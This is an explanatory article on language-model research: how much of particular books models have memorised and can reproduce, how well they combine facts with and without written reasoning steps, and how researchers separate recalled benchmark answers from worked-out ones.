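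A longer prompt reveals more of what a model has already stored. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 50 to 800 tokens, the share of *Beloved* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. The model is unlikely to have simply guessed the text from the extra context, because when they ran the same test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training data ended, they extracted nothing except the copyright notice.

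### Whole books

Earlier studies mostly reported average extraction rates over random passages. Cooper and colleagues instead measured how much of particular books a model had memorised. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They computed the probability of a 50-token passage every ten characters through each book, which made about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one passage above a chosen probability.

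The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*.

| Model | Harry Potter, passages with p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, passages with p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, passages with p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised almost all of the Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984*.

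Each test begins with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that the model can recite a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave the model the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output. They helped only by supplying the next chapter heading when the model stopped. The model produced a nearly exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case, not representative of most of the books they tested.

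*Extracting books from production language models* extended this work to four commercial chatbot models, tested in August and September 2025. It reports recovering more than 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the first Harry Potter book and *1984*, which are in copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. For the Harry Potter book, the share recovered was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words in the right order, so chance resemblances hardly affect these figures.

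Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The figures come mainly from single runs. Settings differed between models, and the researchers used those that had recovered the most text from each one. They warn against ranking the models by these results. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorised the rest of the book too.

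### When a match is not memorisation

A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data and 5,000 from articles written after the data's cutoff date. The model cannot have memorised the newer articles, so any success on them has another explanation.

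When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The rate attributable to predictability was 1.84%, about a quarter of that. When the model had to supply 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Ten matching tokens are therefore weak evidence of memorisation, while 50 are strong.

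Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They compute the model's probability for the suspected passage and for N comparable passages that it cannot have memorised. The test's p-value (a different quantity from the probability p above) is

(1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If 4 of 5,000 comparison passages score at least as high as the suspected one, the p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. Using that threshold would wrongly identify memorisation in about one in a thousand passages that the model had never seen. This holds only if the comparison passages are comparable to the suspected one. For instance, articles written in 2024 might cover less familiar subjects than older ones, and the model would then predict them less well for reasons other than memorisation.

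The way researchers prompt a model can produce false positives too. In an extreme case, they include a passage in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues found that a version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions did this equally well with text from inside and outside its training data. In a less obvious method, researchers search for an unusual prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and they count success as evidence of memorisation if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But it also worked for a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training.

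Famous quotations can also make it look as if a model trained on a book that merely quotes them. The book study included Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. When prompted with text from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it still completed four short stretches of the book. These include passages that Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had very probably memorised from other sources.

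Morris and colleagues argue that producing a passage does not prove memorisation, since a model can sometimes complete text it has never seen. In their experiments on web text without duplicates, the extraction rate for training passages fell as the dataset grew, until it almost exactly equalled the rate for new passages. They attribute all the remaining extraction to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that the training data often contains near-copies of supposedly new passages, and that failing to find memorisation with one method does not discredit evidence from another.

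Both positions treat a model's success on new text as the baseline, but they differ on how far real models exceed it. Morris and colleagues found no excess because they used fairly small models and took unusual care to remove duplicates. Commercial training data, by contrast, contain many copies of popular books. Their scepticism is justified for a single short match, but no plausible baseline explains a model that recites a whole novel.

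### What the tests miss

Exact completion undercounts memorisation. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of them exactly. The rate rose to 1.42% when they counted every passage that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating exactly. Also accepting continuations within five token edits of the original raised it to 2.57%. The same procedure found almost nothing in Wikipedia articles written after the training data ended, so the additional passages are unlikely to be false positives.

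Many of the differences are trivial, such as a space after a dash. Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of reproducing the passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and at least a 71.6% chance of reproducing it exactly or nearly exactly. Exact matching also misses more passages in larger models. Allowing small differences added 76 passages from the novel for the smallest Llama 2 model and 1,606 for the largest. Comparing models by exact matches alone therefore underestimates how much more the larger ones have memorised.

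A model may also have memorised passages that it would practically never produce. To find them, Cooper and colleagues paired books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations from the later books, then took the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage as the limit of what the model could predict without memorisation. These limits ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, passages above the limit covered 68.5% of the book, but passages that the model would produce exactly within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once.

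The figure of 68.5% may overstate how much of the book the model memorised. A probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens means about 38% per token, or a loss of 0.97, which is low for a novel but much higher than the loss on recited text. *The Da Vinci Code* is also famous, and the training data probably contained summaries and discussions of its plot, which would help a model predict its wording. The later book had no such advantage. Some passages just above the limit may therefore reflect knowledge about the book and not a stored copy of its text. When Cooper and colleagues raised the limit by a factor of 100,000, coverage was still 55.6%, so this objection probably affects only part of the result.

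Researchers can also detect traces of training on passages that a model does not reproduce. In a membership inference test, they use the model's loss on a passage to guess whether it was in the training data. Morris and colleagues report a case in which this test scored 0.97 (random guessing scores 0.5), although they could not extract any passages.

### Why chosen books do not give a general rate

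The study of commercial models used thirteen books, plus a newly published book as a control. The researchers recovered four of the thirteen almost completely from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That proportion cannot be generalised to the rest of the model's training data, or even to the other books in it, because they mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Such books are popular, and many copies and quotations of them are online, so other models are likely to have memorised them too. The researchers failed to extract one less famous choice, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models.

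The 200 books in the open-weight study are a broader sample, but do not give a general rate either. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 at random and chose the other 100, which included popular titles and works by authors suing Meta. They caution against treating the results as a general account of Books3. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages they sampled at random from the whole collection, even though it had memorised nearly all of *1984*.

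Measuring the memorisation rate for all training text would require sampling passages at random from the whole training set. Outsiders can do this for open models such as OLMo 2 but not for most commercial ones. The rate would also depend on the test, since different tests gave rates from 0.61% to 2.57% for the same model and the same Wikipedia passages. The rate is probably very low for the average passage. Morris and colleagues' formula predicts that for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, using the loss to guess whether an average passage was in the training data works no better than chance.

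## Failures on multi-step problems and where they persist

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results, each used in the next step. For example, to answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to his mother, Julia. Researchers call each lookup a hop, so this is a two-hop question. They call Lennon, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

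At least four failures can produce a wrong answer. The table shows what each would look like here and how to check for it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model finds Lennon but does not know who his mother was | Ask for Lennon's mother directly |
| Facts not combined | The model answers both single questions correctly but not the combined one | Let the model write down the singer first |
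| Slip | The model writes out the right steps but gets one wrong, for instance by naming Lennon's aunt | Ask again several times and see whether the error recurs |
| Wrong method | The question concerns a cover version, and the model looks up the original singer | Tell the model which procedure to use |

A model is unlikely to slip in a single two-step answer, but slips add up if it has to answer the same question for a hundred songs. Not every failure is a sign of underfitting. If the training data never mentioned Lennon's mother, a model that can't name her hasn't underfitted the data. But if the model knows both facts and had plenty of linked facts to learn from, failing to combine the two means it missed a regularity.

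### Two lookups in one pass

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a network does without writing out the steps. It is harder than written reasoning because a network has a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, and the top layer's result determines the next token. A network asked for the mother of the singer of "Imagine" might identify Lennon in layer 20 but store the fact about his mother in layer 10, which the computation has already passed and cannot return to.

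If the model writes "John Lennon" first, the name becomes part of its input, and the model can use all 32 layers for the second lookup.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) measures how often models fail to combine facts they know. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two component questions it answers correctly. If a model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 48 of them correctly, the gap is 32/80, or 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of roughly 40% in GPT-3 models and reported that it did not shrink as the models grew.

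Later models do better, but the gap has not closed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can reason in writing before it answers. These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-3, because Press and colleagues asked full questions, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the models ten pairs of inputs and outputs and left them to infer the task. Some of the errors may therefore come from misunderstanding the task.

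A correct answer does not prove that a model combined two facts either. The training data may contain the answer to the combined question, or mention the song and the mother together so often that the model associates them directly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

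Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result inside the network using the logit lens, which translates a layer's internal state into the tokens the model would predict if that layer were the last. When Llama 3 3B had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. The model may have gone straight from film to year, although the logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form.

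### Experiments with invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The facts formed 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the individual facts.

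The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy on the 243 new two-hop questions was no better than chance.

The order in which the layers store the facts cannot fully explain this. If the facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy did not improve.

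Models did better when only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B a fictional person's favourite programming language, such as Scala, and then asked who had created that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without written steps. It could recall only about 65% of the real second facts, so it answered correctly on roughly three in ten of the questions where it had both facts. No document in its training data could have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the correct answers are good evidence of latent reasoning.

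Accuracy also rose above zero when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, but that result is weaker evidence. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns from such documents to predict the final answer directly from the first name, which would take only one lookup.

They suspect the bridge entity causes the failures. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. The internal state that makes the network output a name may not work as the starting point for another lookup.

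In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for a similar explanation in a small eight-layer model. They trained it from scratch on artificial facts and on two-hop questions that used only some of these facts. The model eventually answered new two-hop questions if their second fact had also been the second step of a two-hop question in training. If it had learned the second fact only as a standalone fact, accuracy stayed near chance.

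In this model, the lower layers had usually found the answer to a single-fact question by layer 5, and the upper layers only had to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues could use a simple linear formula to imitate the upper layers' work. In a two-hop question, layer 5 held only the bridge entity, and the upper layers had to perform a lookup that they had never learned.

The researchers then made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four and sent the model's internal state through the network twice. The second pass could use the same parameters as the first, and the model succeeded on every type of two-hop question. Large models may divide the hops among their layers less neatly, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers at all.

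### Recent models without written steps

Ordinary pre-training does teach models to combine facts, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on following a link and then retrieving a birth year. Most scored near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only transformers (the standard design for language models) with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens did better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

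Much larger models still often fail to combine facts from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with written reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a chain only if the model could recall every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37–64% of the questions correctly when the chain had two facts, but at most 12% when it had four or more.

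The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts, with invented names so that the models could not rely on memory. They answered every two-fact question correctly and at least 94% of three-fact questions. Kimi, the best on longer chains, fell from 81% correct with four facts to 29% with six. A model that reads facts in the prompt does not have to retrieve them from its parameters, which leaves more of its layers for combining them.

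But models can still fail when the prompt contains all the facts they need. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections away from a given one. The three models could name a direct neighbour 99–100% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9–40% of the time. Unlike a chain of facts, which has one path to follow, this task requires the model to consider several branches and exclude direct neighbours.

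Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested commercial models on questions about real facts, chosen to make lucky guesses unlikely. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), he reported that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4 correctly answered about 10% and 4%. All the models performed at or near chance on four-hop questions.

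OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, goes well beyond this on some tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks, with both models answering without writing out their reasoning. The table lists some of the results.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
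| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no errors even on chains of ten lookups. The comparison is not quite like for like, because Astra got a different instruction, meant to make it answer immediately, and gave one answer per question instead of eight. These differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 92%.

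The researchers also estimated Astra's time horizon without written reasoning, which is the time a person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. They think it is probably 15–40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is fragile. Astra did so well on many benchmarks that the fitted curve gave 2.5 hours, and the researchers lowered this to 19 minutes by adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with assumed scores of zero. On the 16 benchmarks that gave usable separate estimates, the typical horizon was only 2–3 minutes, though this excludes the tasks Astra had mastered.

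Astra's design may partly explain its improvement. According to Forkast, a news site, it uses "recurrent depth", which sounds similar to the repeated passes in Zhang and colleagues' small model. A network that reuses its layers could retrieve a second fact on a later pass. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also mentions years of research and large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the design contributed.

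Extra tokens can help even if they contain no reasoning. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The network could use the additional positions to compute more before it answered, so a test without written steps does not measure a fixed limit on what the model can solve.

### When written steps help

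The benefit of written steps depends on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without them. With written steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 23.1% to 91.1% on grade-school mathematics, but only from 74.1% to 78.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Written steps help little when a question mainly requires one fact. The same model's score on a programming test fell from 74.4% to 45.7% with written steps, though larger models did not show this loss consistently.

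A model sometimes reaches the answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately. On grade-school problems in English and several other widely used languages, the largest model they tested was right about 20% of the time with no written steps. When revealing more steps made an answer correct, this often happened before the solution appeared in the text.

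This was rare on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, where the models mostly needed the written working. Liu and colleagues also found some signs of memorisation, so not every early answer to the easier problems reflects latent reasoning.

### How slips add up

Writing down intermediate results lets a model solve longer problems, but every step is also a chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself, a problem with n steps succeeds with probability

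pⁿ

The table gives this probability for different values.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it solve problems with about ten times as many steps, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps.

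Researchers tested language models on a multi-step task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The models received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the researchers named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even where the smaller models made almost no errors on a single step.

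Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and not only because the text became longer. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the earlier turns, the models made more new errors. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it. GPT-5 with written reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

Dependence between errors can also raise a model's success rate. Suppose a model gets every step right on 90% of problems and 90% of steps right on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it solves about 90% of 100-step problems, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent, because its errors are concentrated in a few problems. Error correction also helps, because if a model with a 1% error rate corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its chance of completing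 100 steps correctly rises to about 90%.

Multiplying probabilities therefore gives a useful first estimate, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning must fail. To predict how a model will do on long problems, researchers need to know whether its errors cluster and how many of them it corrects.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that written reasoning breaks down comes from a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks among three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

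Models that reasoned in writing did no better than ordinary models on the easiest puzzles, but did better on those of medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached that point, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

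The fall in accuracy alone does not support that conclusion, because accuracy falls as solutions get longer even if the solver's skill at each move stays the same. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 0.003% of the time.

Alex Lawsen raised two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply he wrote with the help of a Claude model. He argued that the models ran out of space to list all the Tower of Hanoi moves and sometimes wrote this in their answers. When he asked instead for a program that would print the solution, models could write one. He also pointed out that Apple counted the models' answers as failures on unsolvable instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross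 a river under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about space is only partly convincing. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for ten disks takes around 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 that Apple allowed, even if the model writes it out twice. The solution would not fit at 13 disks, which require 8,191 moves. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out the moves, though it is a sensible way to handle a thousand of them.

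In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's experiments. When they restricted River Crossing to solvable instances, models solved some with over 100 pairs. But models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. This supports a narrower version of Apple's result, that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple moves, even when given the procedure. This failure of execution does not show that the models could not reason.

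A sliding puzzle gives a clearer example of choosing the wrong method. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes asking several models of the same period for the shortest way to rearrange six pieces on a board of nine squares. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces. GPT-4.5 said its 30-move solution was the shortest, although the puzzle can be solved in 15.

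When the author asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it the puzzle, it described a suitable algorithm. It then wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. Claude had therefore known a suitable method but not used it. This was an informal test with few attempts, but it shows why failing a puzzle is poor evidence of missing knowledge.

### Reasoning in late 2026

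Claims about weak reasoning that rest on models from 2025 or earlier need checking against newer results. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the news outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch has since corrected the problem set, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections cannot account for most of the difference.

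ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. OpenAI reports 99% for GPT-6 Astra, but this depends on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, and it is still a very large increase in six months.

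The research organisation METR measures the length of the software and research tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that this time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

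A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If failures came at a constant rate over time, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would have a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Real failures probably cluster, as in the arithmetic above, so the true figure could be quite different.

These results make several older claims out of date. Language models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, which Balesni and colleagues had already shown in a limited form, and Astra can follow ten lookups in a row. The compositionality gap shrinks as models get larger, at least up to a point. Models can also carry out long sequences of simple steps and solve difficult mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles that earlier models almost always failed. Some of the gains may come from training on similar problems, which testing models on altered versions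 can help detect.

The open models that Detkov and colleagues tested in 2026 still cannot reliably combine two known facts from memory. Even Astra gets most of the sudoku, crossword and KenKen puzzles wrong when it has to answer at once, though this does not show that it would fail if it could write out its working.

The BrainBench questions that the Claude and GPT-5.4 models missed are a different case. They are short and meant to be easy for people, so missing facts or an accumulation of small errors probably didn't cause the failures. It is more plausible that the models chose the wrong method, for instance by treating a question as the familiar riddle it resembles. These models came before Astra, and newer ones may do better.

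## Telling recalled answers from worked-out ones

In a well-known riddle, a father and son have a traffic accident. The father dies, and the surgeon sees the injured boy in the operating room and cries out that he is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023) includes the riddle among its test questions for language models. A user of Le Chat, Mistral AI's chatbot, tried an altered version that describes the surgeon as "emphatically male" and as the boy's father. The chatbot still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and said that the riddle exposes a gender bias.

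This answer is evidence of memorisation because the original riddle and its explanations suggest a mother, but nothing in the altered text does. It is also evidence of failed reasoning because the correct answer was in the question and the model did not use it.

One conversation shows only that this can happen, not that the model stored a particular passage. People tell the riddle in many wordings, and a model could learn from all of them that a puzzle about a surgeon and an injured son ends with "the mother". To find out whether the model stored the text itself, researchers would have to test whether it can recite the riddle. They could also state plainly that a surgeon is a boy's father and ask how the two are related. If the model answers correctly, it has the ability but failed to use it when the question looked like the riddle.

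### Contamination

Recall is easy to notice in the altered riddle because the recalled answer is wrong. On an ordinary test, the recalled answer is right and looks the same as one the model worked out. Researchers therefore worry about contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Developers commonly remove training documents that share long strings of words with known tests, but this can miss reworded copies of test questions.

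How much contamination adds to a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share c of the test questions and would solve any question without recall with probability a. Then

score on the old test = c + (1 − c) · a

If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction c of a test and can work out a fraction a of the rest, it scores c + (1 − c) · a. On new questions of the same difficulty it scores a, so the drop is c · (1 − a). When c is 20%, a model that can solve half of such questions scores 60% on the old test and 50% on the new one. A model that can solve 95% of them scores 96% and 95%, so a strong model may lose only one point on new questions despite having memorised a fifth of the old test.

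### New questions matched to an old test

To measure such a drop, researchers can write a new test that is as hard as the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from language models. The team discarded problems for which a second person got a different answer and those that failed a quality check, then selected from the rest so that the answers were about as large as in GSM8K. This left 1,205 problems, called GSM1k.

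The design changes every question but keeps the subject, the number of steps and the size of the answers about the same. To check the match, the team showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were probably no harder.

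Some models nevertheless lost up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the strongest models of mid-2024 lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues also found that models which gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This correlation is better evidence of memorisation than the drops alone.

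The models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k. If it had solved exactly half, recalling about 12% of the GSM8K answers would explain that drop, so most of its correct answers were not recalled. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The researchers doubt that its developer protected only this model from contamination, and they suggest that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test. By the formula above, such a model could also have memorised part of GSM8K with only a small drop.

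### Changed names, numbers and clauses

In a perturbation test, researchers make small changes to old questions instead of writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but otherwise the same wording and solution steps. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that required more working, and a further set by adding a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

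The table gives the accuracy of four of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on typical altered ones. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. They suggest contamination as one explanation, and hypothesise that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

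The second column of results does not support such a strong conclusion for GPT-4o. Once the numbers in a question change, the old answer is usually wrong, so a model that recited stored answers would fail. GPT-4o scored 94.9%, so it could almost never have been doing this. It could still have learned a solution template for each kind of problem, but applying a template to new numbers takes more than recalling an answer.

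The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In many school problems, a phrase like "but five of them" calls for subtraction, so the models may have applied a pattern that usually works.

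Some of these questions are less clear than others. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, though a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that is left. Another question is hard to misread, but o1-preview got it wrong by using last year's prices. It gives today's prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now.

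Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models were only following the convention that every detail in a school problem matters. They put eight solved problems with irrelevant clauses into the prompt, to show the models that such clauses should be ignored. This did not help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse, so the convention is a weak explanation for these two small models. The results are from 2024, and even then accuracy on these questions ranged from 4.1% for the weakest model to 77.4% for o1-preview, so we can infer little from them about how models of 2026 would do.

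### Changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of tasks but kept the general procedure for solving them. They built eleven of these "counterfactual" tasks, covering arithmetic, programming, logic, grammar, spatial reasoning, drawing, music, chess and a card game. In the arithmetic task, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 14 + 27 is 42 instead of 41.

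When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. To check that it had understood the changed rule, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the number that comes after a given one in base 9, and it answered correctly 90% of the time. In another task, GPT-4 had to predict the output of Python programs. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when the programs used a made-up version of the language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

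GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the less common bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity matters, since base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 16 is. But the models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, and models that did well on a task under the usual rules tended to do well on the changed version too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

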